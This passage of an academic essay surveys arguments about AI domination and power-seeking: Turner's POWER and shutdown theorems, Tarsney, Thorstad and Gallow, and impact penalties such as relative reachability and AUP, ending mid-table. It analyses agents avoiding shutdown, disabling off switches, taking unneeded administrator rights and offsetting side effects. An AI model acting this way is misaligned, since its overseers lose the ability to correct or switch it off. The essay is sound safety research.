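This argument relies heavily on the premise that nobody could resist the system. Sparrow takes this premise from the literature he is criticizing, and describes it as an article of faith there. His conclusion weakens the more people can correct the agent or switch it off, because it then dominates them less, however clever it is.

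Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. Sparrow's reasons apply just as well to an all-powerful and perfectly good God, so anyone who would like such a God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to strike at any alien civilization that might become a threat. An AI that can never act against human interests fails to prevent the slaughter, while one that can act against them steps in. Luck thinks the second AI is better even though it dominates people. He argues that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have alongside a dominator that would interfere only when that was right. Parents, for example, should dominate their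 children as little as they can, but they could not care for them properly without any power to dominate them.

The comparison with parents also supports Sparrow's argument. Children grow up, and until then a teacher or neighbour can report a cruel parent to someone with more power. Adults under a superintelligence could not expect to outgrow it or to find a stronger authority to appeal to. Luck grants that adults are not like children, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. That doubt is most of the problem, because people would need to settle it before giving up power they could not take back.

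Other critics reject Pettit's account of freedom. *Digital Domination* cites Ian Carter among those who defend freedom as non-interference. On this kind of view, freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. This seems right about the difference between a slave whose master leaves him alone and one whose master beats him. But it requires estimating that probability, and past restraint is poor evidence if the master may be a purposive Daoist, or a helper that yields only until the prize is large enough.

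*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether institutions could solve the problem. It considers a superintelligent authority that tries to fulfil its mandate, works within a limited domain, and needs regular renewal from human institutions that can also dissolve it. Human rulers have handed power back before. The Romans made Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC, and he dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once, much as chapter 9 of the *Daodejing* advises. But Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator's advantage in ability was limited, and because he lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he did not.

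Similarly, legislators can tell whether a modern central bank is meeting its inflation target, question its head and appoint another. Rost argues that if an agent were radically more capable than its overseers, they could no longer judge its performance, so openness, justification and sanctions would all fail. Even a legal right to switch the agent off would help little if nobody could tell when to use it. Rost therefore thinks domination by a permanently superior agent calls for new political theory rather than better institutional design, but allows that several systems checking one another might change the result.

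### Daoist writers on AI

Two writers who apply Daoism to AI give most of their advice to people. In *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, D'Ambrosio (2025) criticizes the hope that algorithms will let us know, predict and control the world. He worries that people who rely on algorithms will come to think like them. One of his examples is the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a sweet every time she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she made the boy drink more water. Another is a gardener in the *Zhuangzi* who carries water to his plants by hand and refuses a labour-saving lever for fear that using a machine would make his heart mechanical. D'Ambrosio interprets chapter 57 of the *Daodejing* as advice to let things follow their own course and be content with predicting little.

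D'Ambrosio asks developers and users to be humbler, to adopt AI less hastily, and to think about where they want it at all. His one suggestion about the machines themselves builds on a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for AI that starts out uncertain about what people prefer and learns it from their behaviour. D'Ambrosio suggests that such a system might stay uncertain, and might enhance people's preferences instead of trying to maximize their fulfilment.

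This is a suggestion about conduct, but he doesn't develop it or relate it to power. An agent that is never sure what people want may keep asking them politely, and could still collect every permission it can get. D'Ambrosio also leaves aside the strategic reading of the *Daodejing* that Han Fei used, which is the reading that should concern anyone worried about an agent's motives. He considers it beyond the scope of his article.

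In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song explains why many Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place human beings at the top of the universe. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a digital being might be another kind of super-being, and some scholars have begun to think of AIs as possible companions or friends. Song advises people to examine and restrain themselves and give up zero-sum competition, since they won't create morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves. Song also says people should guide AI, and sometimes suppress it, out of respect for natural ways of life.

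Developers' attitudes could affect what they build. A company less eager to beat its rivals might give its agents fewer permissions and take longer to test them. But modest developers can still build a power-accumulating agent by accident, since even an innocent goal like collecting cans can lead to that behavior. Song is calm about living alongside super-beings, but this does not answer Sparrow's question of whether people could refuse them anything.

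## Whether most goals give a reason to gain power

A can-collecting robot has a reason to charge its battery first, but a few examples like this can't show how common such reasons are. We can just as easily think of goals that give no reason to gain power. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. A claim about most goals requires ways to measure power and count goals, and Turner and colleagues proposed both.

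### POWER

Their measure, which they write in capitals, gives a number to each state s that an agent might be in:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function representing a goal that the agent might have, and the average runs over many such functions. V(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward that the agent can expect under R if it starts in s. That total includes R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest into an average per step. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every later step has a total of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying this total by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1.

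Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in the off state stays there and gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average value of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will choose the better one, so its POWER is the average value of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. With three such states its POWER is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1), so each further state adds less. A state also adds less if the agent can't stay in it. If the agent can stay in one state but can visit the other only at every second step, its POWER falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

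A lesser result in the paper is that if an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ (for rewards between 0 and 1). At γ = 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01. So if the clinic's booking agent can give itself administrator rights at any time, it has almost as much POWER without the rights as with them. Giving back access greatly reduces a helper's POWER only if the helper can't easily regain it.

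POWER measures an agent's power to do things and treats other people only as part of the agent's surroundings. It also assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action. Under that assumption, everyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, even though no one knows which numbers to choose. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version that counts only what the agent knows how to do. Under this version, the booking agent would gain power just by finding out where the clinic keeps its settings.

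The measure also depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal rewarded only being off, the off state would have the most POWER.

### Counting goals by permutation

Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and consider every permutation of its rewards among the states, so that their results don't depend on one particular choice of goals. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many permutations support it as oppose it.

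Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can run into a ghost and die or can survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The same count works for an agent that can let someone switch it off or can stay on and then settle into one of two jobs. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six possible assignments:

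| Off | Sorting post | Watering plants | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six assignments. We can also see this without listing them all. In any assignment where off is best, swapping the reward for off with the reward for either sorting post or watering plants makes staying on best. Each assignment that favours off therefore yields two that favour staying on, and no two of these are the same.

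Turner and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works in larger environments with many paths. One action keeps more options open than another if its possible futures contain a copy of the other's, meaning the same pattern of states under different labels. If the agent can reach these futures only by taking one of the two actions now, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. Under a similar condition, it also tends to lead to more POWER. Keeping options open can require caution as well as ambition. For example, a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it at once, because that would rule out every future with an intact vase.

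The result on shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the long run matters. For any given lasting state, most reward functions lead such an agent to end up in a different one if others are available. A robot can pause in the middle of a room without staying there, but once it is shut down it stays off, so for most reward functions the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown entirely.

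These proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that observes its situation fully and acts optimally, and an environment with the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues point out that many real tasks are not fully observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but do not prove, that farsighted optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also had no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

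They also don't prove that an agent with most goals will always choose the action that leads to the most POWER. In one of their examples, an agent can reach three lasting states by one road but only two of them by a more direct road. POWER is 3/4 at the end of the first road and 2/3 at the end of the direct one. But if the rewards are random, the best of the three states has a two-in-three chance of being on the direct road. The first road is then a detour, so the road with more POWER is optimal only a third of the time.

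In his dissertation, Turner (2022) argued for the stronger conclusion that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with people's own. But a count of permutations gives the probability that a real agent will resist only if each permutation is about equally likely to be the agent's goal.

### Agents that are trained and not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument holds even if agents aren't optimal. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training method that takes a reward function and produces an agent. They call a procedure retargetable if permuting its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to set A has n permutations that lead to set B, and the resulting settings are all different. Then at least n times as many settings lead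 to B as to A. In the table of six assignments, n is 2.

A procedure can be retargetable without being intelligent. One example is a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more realistic case, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more of the game's possible screens lie outside the first room than inside it. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave that room, so no choice of rewards for the items in the game could make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as the key in the first one. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping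 the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks. In 2022 they thought existing agents posed no danger because the agents were too incompetent to learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. Agents have become far more capable since then, so this is less reassuring now.

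The outcome of the count depends on whether one permutes rewards over moves or over outcomes. Suppose the player has five possible moves and will die at the start of the game unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings attach rewards directly to moves, most will favour one of the other four, and the player will die. If they attach rewards to where the player ends up, most will favour the ladder. The tendency to stay alive therefore belongs to agents that choose moves for their consequences. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that are retargetable only over actions as less worrying but also less useful.

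This still leaves out how training affects an agent's goals. Turner and Tadepalli note that a trained agent may not be aiming at its reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals that are compatible with training, meaning those under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. Many goals may be compatible. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

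Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue but can't reach any state it visited in training. The rewards of these new states had no effect on training, so permuting them always gives another compatible goal. The agent can receive the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If shutting down is best under the agent's goal and γ is high enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those other states makes it better to continue. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

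To move from a claim about goals to one about agents, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all and that it is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. They also assume that no reward is negative and that the new situation has nothing in common with training. Their conclusion depends mostly on this last assumption and on the random choice of goal. An agent that accepted shutdown in a thousand different training situations would presumably have learned something that applied to the next one, but in this model nothing carries over. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions as matters for further research. They do show that perfect behaviour in training is compatible with goals that favour the opposite behaviour elsewhere.

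### Ranking options by power

Tarsney wanted a more general result, without the special assumptions about rewards at every step. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many final outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a value, and the agent maximizes expected value. A plan for getting through the tree fixes the probability of each outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent in a more powerful position has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

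Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving it a random utility function. The random draw favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines four ways position A can give more power than position B, and works out how a random agent would choose between A and B.

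| Relation | Meaning | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |

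Even if A includes all of B's lotteries, the agent may not choose A, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it. But if A improves on B in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can find something better in A. Such an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance to get from B to A.

Relabelling outcomes weakens the results. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of the two lotteries from going down, so going down gives more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. Yet an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and a random agent is equally likely to have either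 preference.

Survival is a fairly good example of inclusion. An agent that survives can do nothing, which has roughly the same effect on the world as being dead, or it can do something else. Free information is similar, because the agent can ignore it. Resources such as money and computing capacity come closest to interiority if they make the agent better at everything it might want to do, though Tarsney admits that this is quite idealized. Real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. An agent that spends the morning earning money gives up the option of spending it on something else.

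Because of these trade-offs, power often can't rank an agent's options at all, and Tarsney proves that no better definition would fix this. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster will take the first option, because it rules the disaster out, while the second leaves a 1/12 risk. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes will take the second, because it gives a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Predicting which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore requires knowing whether agents of this kind are mostly easy or hard to please, which no ranking by power can tell us.

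An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a chance of near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for this kind of agent, whatever it wants, and a position close to absolute power is nearly as good. An agent might still decline if it expected to do very well anyway or if the downsides of trying were too great. But in a world with many powerful parties, much like the present one, even the strongest can't hope to come close to absolute power, and pursuing power is very risky. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the theorems about what agents will do in such a world.

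He also separates having power from taking it away from others. If a group of friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever any of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings, and none has less because the others have it too. One person's power reduces another's only when people want different things and will not give way. A helper's gain in power therefore matters more when its principals have reason to disagree with it.

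### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: power may help an agent achieve many goals, the agent may therefore be likely to pursue power, and it may pursue so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that leading arguments for AI catastrophe need the third claim, and that the theorems don't establish it. His example is that most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it. People who care about others, fairness and the law don't give these up whenever doing so would be useful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this general point. They note that a state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

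Thorstad first charges Turner and colleagues with premise shifting. Their main results concern shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't turn off an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it gives no reason to think that a system would try. POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might seek it to benefit humanity or to save the whales.

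This is a strong objection to an argument about human extinction, but it matters less to whether a helper can avoid accumulating power, because much smaller failures count. An assistant that keeps permissions it doesn't need or avoids being switched off has failed as a non-contending helper, even if it would never harm anyone. Near-absolute power may also link modest power-seeking to extreme power-seeking, but only for agents that have a real chance of getting it.

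Thorstad next objects that the problem would be easy to fix. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless and internal, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, its possible futures contain a copy of those available anywhere else, and the permutation argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. A simpler version keeps the off state and the two jobs from the earlier table and adds five harmless end states as Dreamland. With eight different rewards, each state has the highest reward in one-eighth of the permutations, so Dreamland is best in 5 cases out of 8, staying on to work in 2, and being off in 1.

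Either these agents really would go to Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they would see that its many states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second view. But if it is right, we can infer little about what an agent will choose from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

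A defender could reply that an agent with random goals would go to Dreamland, but nobody would keep a booking agent that spent the day counting sheep. Designers select agents that prefer work, so Dreamland offers less protection than the count suggests. But this reply gives up the assumption of random goals. Tarsney's plain inclusion holds up better. Dreamland contains none of the outcomes that work leads to, so it gives more power than work only after relabelling, and an agent that cares about appointments has no reason to treat counted sheep as appointments.

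Thorstad also argues that permutations are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearranged versions of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder are also options, most permutations give a crime the highest value. Yet the extra options make him no more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and not from shuffling. He thinks a capable agent with decent training likewise need not be lucky to prefer shutdown to harm.

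This seems right about permutations in general. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer it by restricting the count to permutations that training can't rule out, but they go to the other extreme by assuming that lessons from training never carry over to new states. Experiments are needed to find out how much carries over. The objection doesn't apply to interiority, because interiority doesn't depend on permutations. If a position improves an agent's prospects in every direction, every agent that cares about the outcome will prefer it, including one whose goals people chose carefully.

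Thorstad had criticized the theorems in an earlier paper, and *What power seeking theorems do not show* is probably the version Tarsney was responding to. Tarsney presents his results as a partial defence of one premise in the argument for catastrophe, and he doesn't claim that real agents will have random or nearly random goals.

### Gallow's objection

Being a billionaire would be useful, but most people don't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow uses this case to distinguish what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. When people say an agent has an "incentive" to gain power, they often leave unclear which of the two they mean. It is easier to defend the claim that power would be useful to the agent, but only the claim that pursuing power is rational predicts the agent's behaviour.

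*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related difficulty that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to promote a goal. If administrator rights raised the share of filled appointments from 98% to 98.1%, they would promote the booking agent's goal on some accounts, but so small a gain would give the agent little reason to go to much trouble to get them.

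Gallow tests the claim about pursuit on an agent with random desires and finds that the result depends on the number of actions available. In a single choice between any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Only with three or more is it biased towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain outcome may be very good or very bad for the agent's goals, while the value of an action with many possible outcomes tends to average out, so it is less often the best option. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three actions that differ in this way have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. This bias need not favour the things people worry about, such as self-improvement and survival. Self-improvement could leave more to chance because an agent may not know what it would choose after improving its own intelligence. The survival of a highly disruptive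 agent could also leave more to chance.

Gallow finds that agents making a sequence of choices are biased towards actions that give them more choices later. This agrees with the results on keeping options open, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer others to interact with.

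Gallow's deepest disagreement with the theorems is about what agents can care about. The theorems usually assume that different actions can lead to the same outcome and that the agent cares only about the outcome. Gallow thinks real choices are different, because how an agent reached an outcome is also a fact about the world, and the agent may have desires about it. Someone who takes the key to a neighbour's house and never uses it is in a different situation from someone who never took it. On this view, taking the key adds options but also removes the option of never having taken it. The sages of the *Daodejing*, who "do not accumulate", would presumably care whether they had taken the key, even if they never used it.

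Tarsney concedes that an aversion to power of this sort could prevent an agent from choosing even the most advantageous position. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so agents might still choose power more often on balance. He also denies that his results are trivial, since they imply that agents may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power, not just accept it when it requires neither.

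Another possible reply is that ordinary goals don't fit Gallow's assumption that learning how much an agent values one possible world tells us nothing about how much it values another. An agent that wants full appointment books values two worlds equally if they differ only in who holds which password. The simpler picture in the theorems is fairly accurate for an agent like that, because the agent doesn't care how it fills the appointments.

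### A helper whose goal designers choose

Designers don't pick a helper's goal at random. Turner and colleagues recognize that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. So a count such as four cases out of six doesn't give the probability that the booking agent will try to get administrator rights. That depends on its goal, how long it expects to pursue that goal, and what it would have to give up to get the rights.

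Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent could fill two appointments in the time it takes to get the rights, and that the rights then let it fill one extra appointment every ten days. If the agent discounts the future by a factor of γ per day, the extra appointments are worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 0.9 appointments, less than the two it would give up, so the agent leaves the rights alone. At γ = 0.99 it is 9.9, so the agent pursues them. The agent has the same goal in both cases, one that any clinic might choose. If the job lasted only ten days, the rights could bring at most one extra appointment, so even a perfectly patient agent would not pursue them. The rights would also be much less valuable if the receptionist answered requests quickly.

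Designers can therefore weaken the reason to gain power by giving the agent shorter tasks, making power harder to get, or making the agent care about how it gets its results. Sometimes they will want to leave that reason in place. For example, Turner and Tadepalli mention a map-making robot and say people would want it to keep itself running.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about goals that take account of the means used to achieve them. He quotes Stuart Russell on a standard worry, that an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Language models clearly can understand instructions in a way that a hand-written reward function cannot. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long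 task, when it could gain some minor extra access and nobody has asked whether taking it would be wrong.

An aversion to unneeded power also has to apply in situations that training didn't cover. A clinic could test its booking agent by offering it administrator rights a hundred times, and the agent could decline every time. Its goal might be to avoid any permissions its work doesn't require, or only to avoid administrator rights in that system. With the second goal, it might accept full access to the payroll as soon as someone connected it.

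## Penalizing an agent for its effects and its gains in power

Training an agent to decline one kind of access does not guarantee that it will decline another. An impact penalty is meant to cover all such cases with one rule. The designer subtracts from the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own abilities, which gives it a reason to do its job without changing much else.

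### Side effects

Impact penalties began as a way to prevent accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task didn't require and the designer didn't want. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and no list of such side effects is likely to be complete.

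Designers might therefore penalize the agent for any change it makes to its environment. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and a random change is more likely to make those surroundings worse than better.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing an agent for getting into positions where it could easily cause side effects. For example, it would be better for a cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it had no plan to use the water inside. This is very close to the worry about an agent that holds administrator rights it never uses. But the best-known measure of such potential, which is based on how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next, gives odd results. A button that cuts the power to a million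 houses counts as only one bit of control, because the agent can only press it or not press it. An agent penalized for having options might also smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices that go into any impact penalty. The first is the baseline, the course of events the designer compares the agent's impact to. The second is how to measure the world's departure from that baseline.

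Their own measure uses the reachability R(x, y) of a state y from a state x. This is 1 if the agent is already in y, shrinks by a constant factor for every step the agent needs to get there, and is 0 if it can never get there. The penalty for being in the present state is

the average over all states y of max(R(baseline, y) − R(present, y), 0)

The agent receives a penalty for every state that is harder to reach than it would have been in the baseline. Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten places in a room with two vases, each either whole or broken. That makes 40 states, and if we ignore distances, the robot can reach all of them while both vases are whole. After it breaks one vase it can reach only 20, for a penalty of 1/2. After it breaks both it can reach 10, for a penalty of 3/4. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, and gives the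 maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. A robot that has broken one vase then receives no further penalty for breaking the other.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this difference in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box aside, where it can still move it. Agents penalized using the simpler measure took the short route, and agents penalized using relative reachability took the longer one.

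Because of the "max" in the formula, relative reachability penalizes an agent only for losses in reachability. An agent that gains administrator rights can reach more states than before, so it receives no penalty for the gain.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, does charge for gains. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main reward R. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it keeps track of how well it could achieve them. Its reward for taking action a in state s becomes

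R(s, a) − λ × [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / SCALE(s)

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. The sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and the penalty is divided by it so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

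Turner and colleagues expected designers to get reward functions wrong and correct them later. They wanted the agent to still be able to achieve the right goal after the correction, although nobody could say in advance what that goal was. They therefore proposed preserving the agent's ability to achieve many other goals, even random ones. Breaking an expensive machine, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs the machine, and the right goal may well be one of them.

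One reason to penalize an agent for becoming more able is that designers have to be able to correct it. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off can do far better on almost any goal than it could have done once it was off. A penalty on losses alone would not count this gain. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) count it as a bonus that AUP gives an agent a reason not to amass power. The quantity in AUP's formula is closely related to POWER, since both depend on how well an agent could do across many goals.

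### The booking agent with a penalty

Suppose the clinic's booking agent earns 8 for booking with its original access, 10 for taking administrator rights and 0 for doing nothing. Its designers choose three auxiliary goals. With made-up numbers, the agent could achieve them this well after each action:

| Action | Keeping emergency slots free | Correcting bills | Updating staff accounts | Total change |
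|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Book with original access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Take administrator rights | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The scale is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Booking therefore scores 8 − 0.1λ, taking the rights scores 10 − 0.7λ, and doing nothing scores 0. If λ is below about 3.3, the agent takes the rights. Between about 3.3 and 80, it books with the access it has, and above 80 it does nothing. If the penalty covered only losses, taking the rights would score 10 at every λ, so the agent would always take them.

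The range from 3.3 to 80 is wide because ordinary booking hardly affects the auxiliary goals. If booking changed them by 5 instead of 1, the agent would book only when λ was between 10 and 16. If it changed them by 6, no value of λ would make the agent book, and raising λ would switch it directly from taking the rights to doing nothing.

Designers can't look these numbers up for a real agent. The usual advice is to start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that this can skip the useful range. In the version with a range from 10 to 16, a designer who starts at 36 and keeps halving λ will see an idle agent at 18 and one that takes the rights at 9. Naiff and Goel add that the agent may foresee long-term effects that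 its designers don't, so the designers may think λ is in the safe range when it isn't.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but this baseline can penalize the agent for changes that other people make. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With relative reachability measured from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because it could never have restored that state once the customer had eaten the sushi. A clinic's agent with this baseline would likewise have a reason to stop the receptionist from deleting old records.

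Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that baseline too, so the agent doesn't interfere. But this baseline causes a problem when an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so saving it counts as an effect. With most versions of the penalty, agents took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break. Researchers call this offsetting, and it differs from the conduct of the sages in the *Daodejing*, who move on when their work is done but leave the work in place.

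Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with skipping only that action, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there is the same as doing nothing, so it incurs no penalty. But this comparison can miss effects that come later, as many do. If an agent has two chances to disable its off switch, using the first is barely different from waiting one step and using the second. Under a goal that rewards staying on, with a discount factor of γ = 0.996, the difference is 1, although staying on is worth 250 in total. The agent therefore has to look ahead and compare what follows if it acts once and then does nothing with what follows if it does nothing throughout.

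But undoing an effect is sometimes good. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door, but does not reduce that penalty when it closes the door.

The same applies to returning access, which matters more for a non-contending helper. Suppose the booking agent already has administrator rights. Doing nothing now means keeping them, so under the stepwise baseline, handing them back changes its attainable values by 7 and incurs a penalty. Under the baseline in which it never acted, handing them back removes a penalty it would otherwise keep incurring. So the stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing its own good work, but also gives it a reason to keep the power it already has.

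*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna and others, replaces the penalty with an extra reward for staying able to carry out possible future tasks. The reward is designed to give the agent no reason to block other people's changes, though the proof of this doesn't yet cover environments with chance events. The same researchers suggested allowing offsetting but continuing to reward the agent while its task stays done, so that it has a reason to leave the vase whole. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this might also outweigh bad side effects, and that many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes also has a new reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues prefer a baseline that separates the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from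 the consequences of steps along the way, which it may undo. This requires a causal model of the task, and they leave tasks without a definite goal state as an open problem.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes. The agent would therefore get no extra penalty for spilling coffee over the passengers, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Doing nothing can also become less safe over time. An agent that manages a clinic's diary can safely do nothing on its first day, but this is less safe after a year, when nobody else remembers how to run the diary.

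### The early experiments

The first experiments with AUP used agents that were tiny by present standards, but they show which parts of the formula matter. Turner and colleagues used five small grids, each with a tempting side effect. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to somebody. It had 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. The full version of AUP used the stepwise baseline, penalized both gains and losses, and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

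| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
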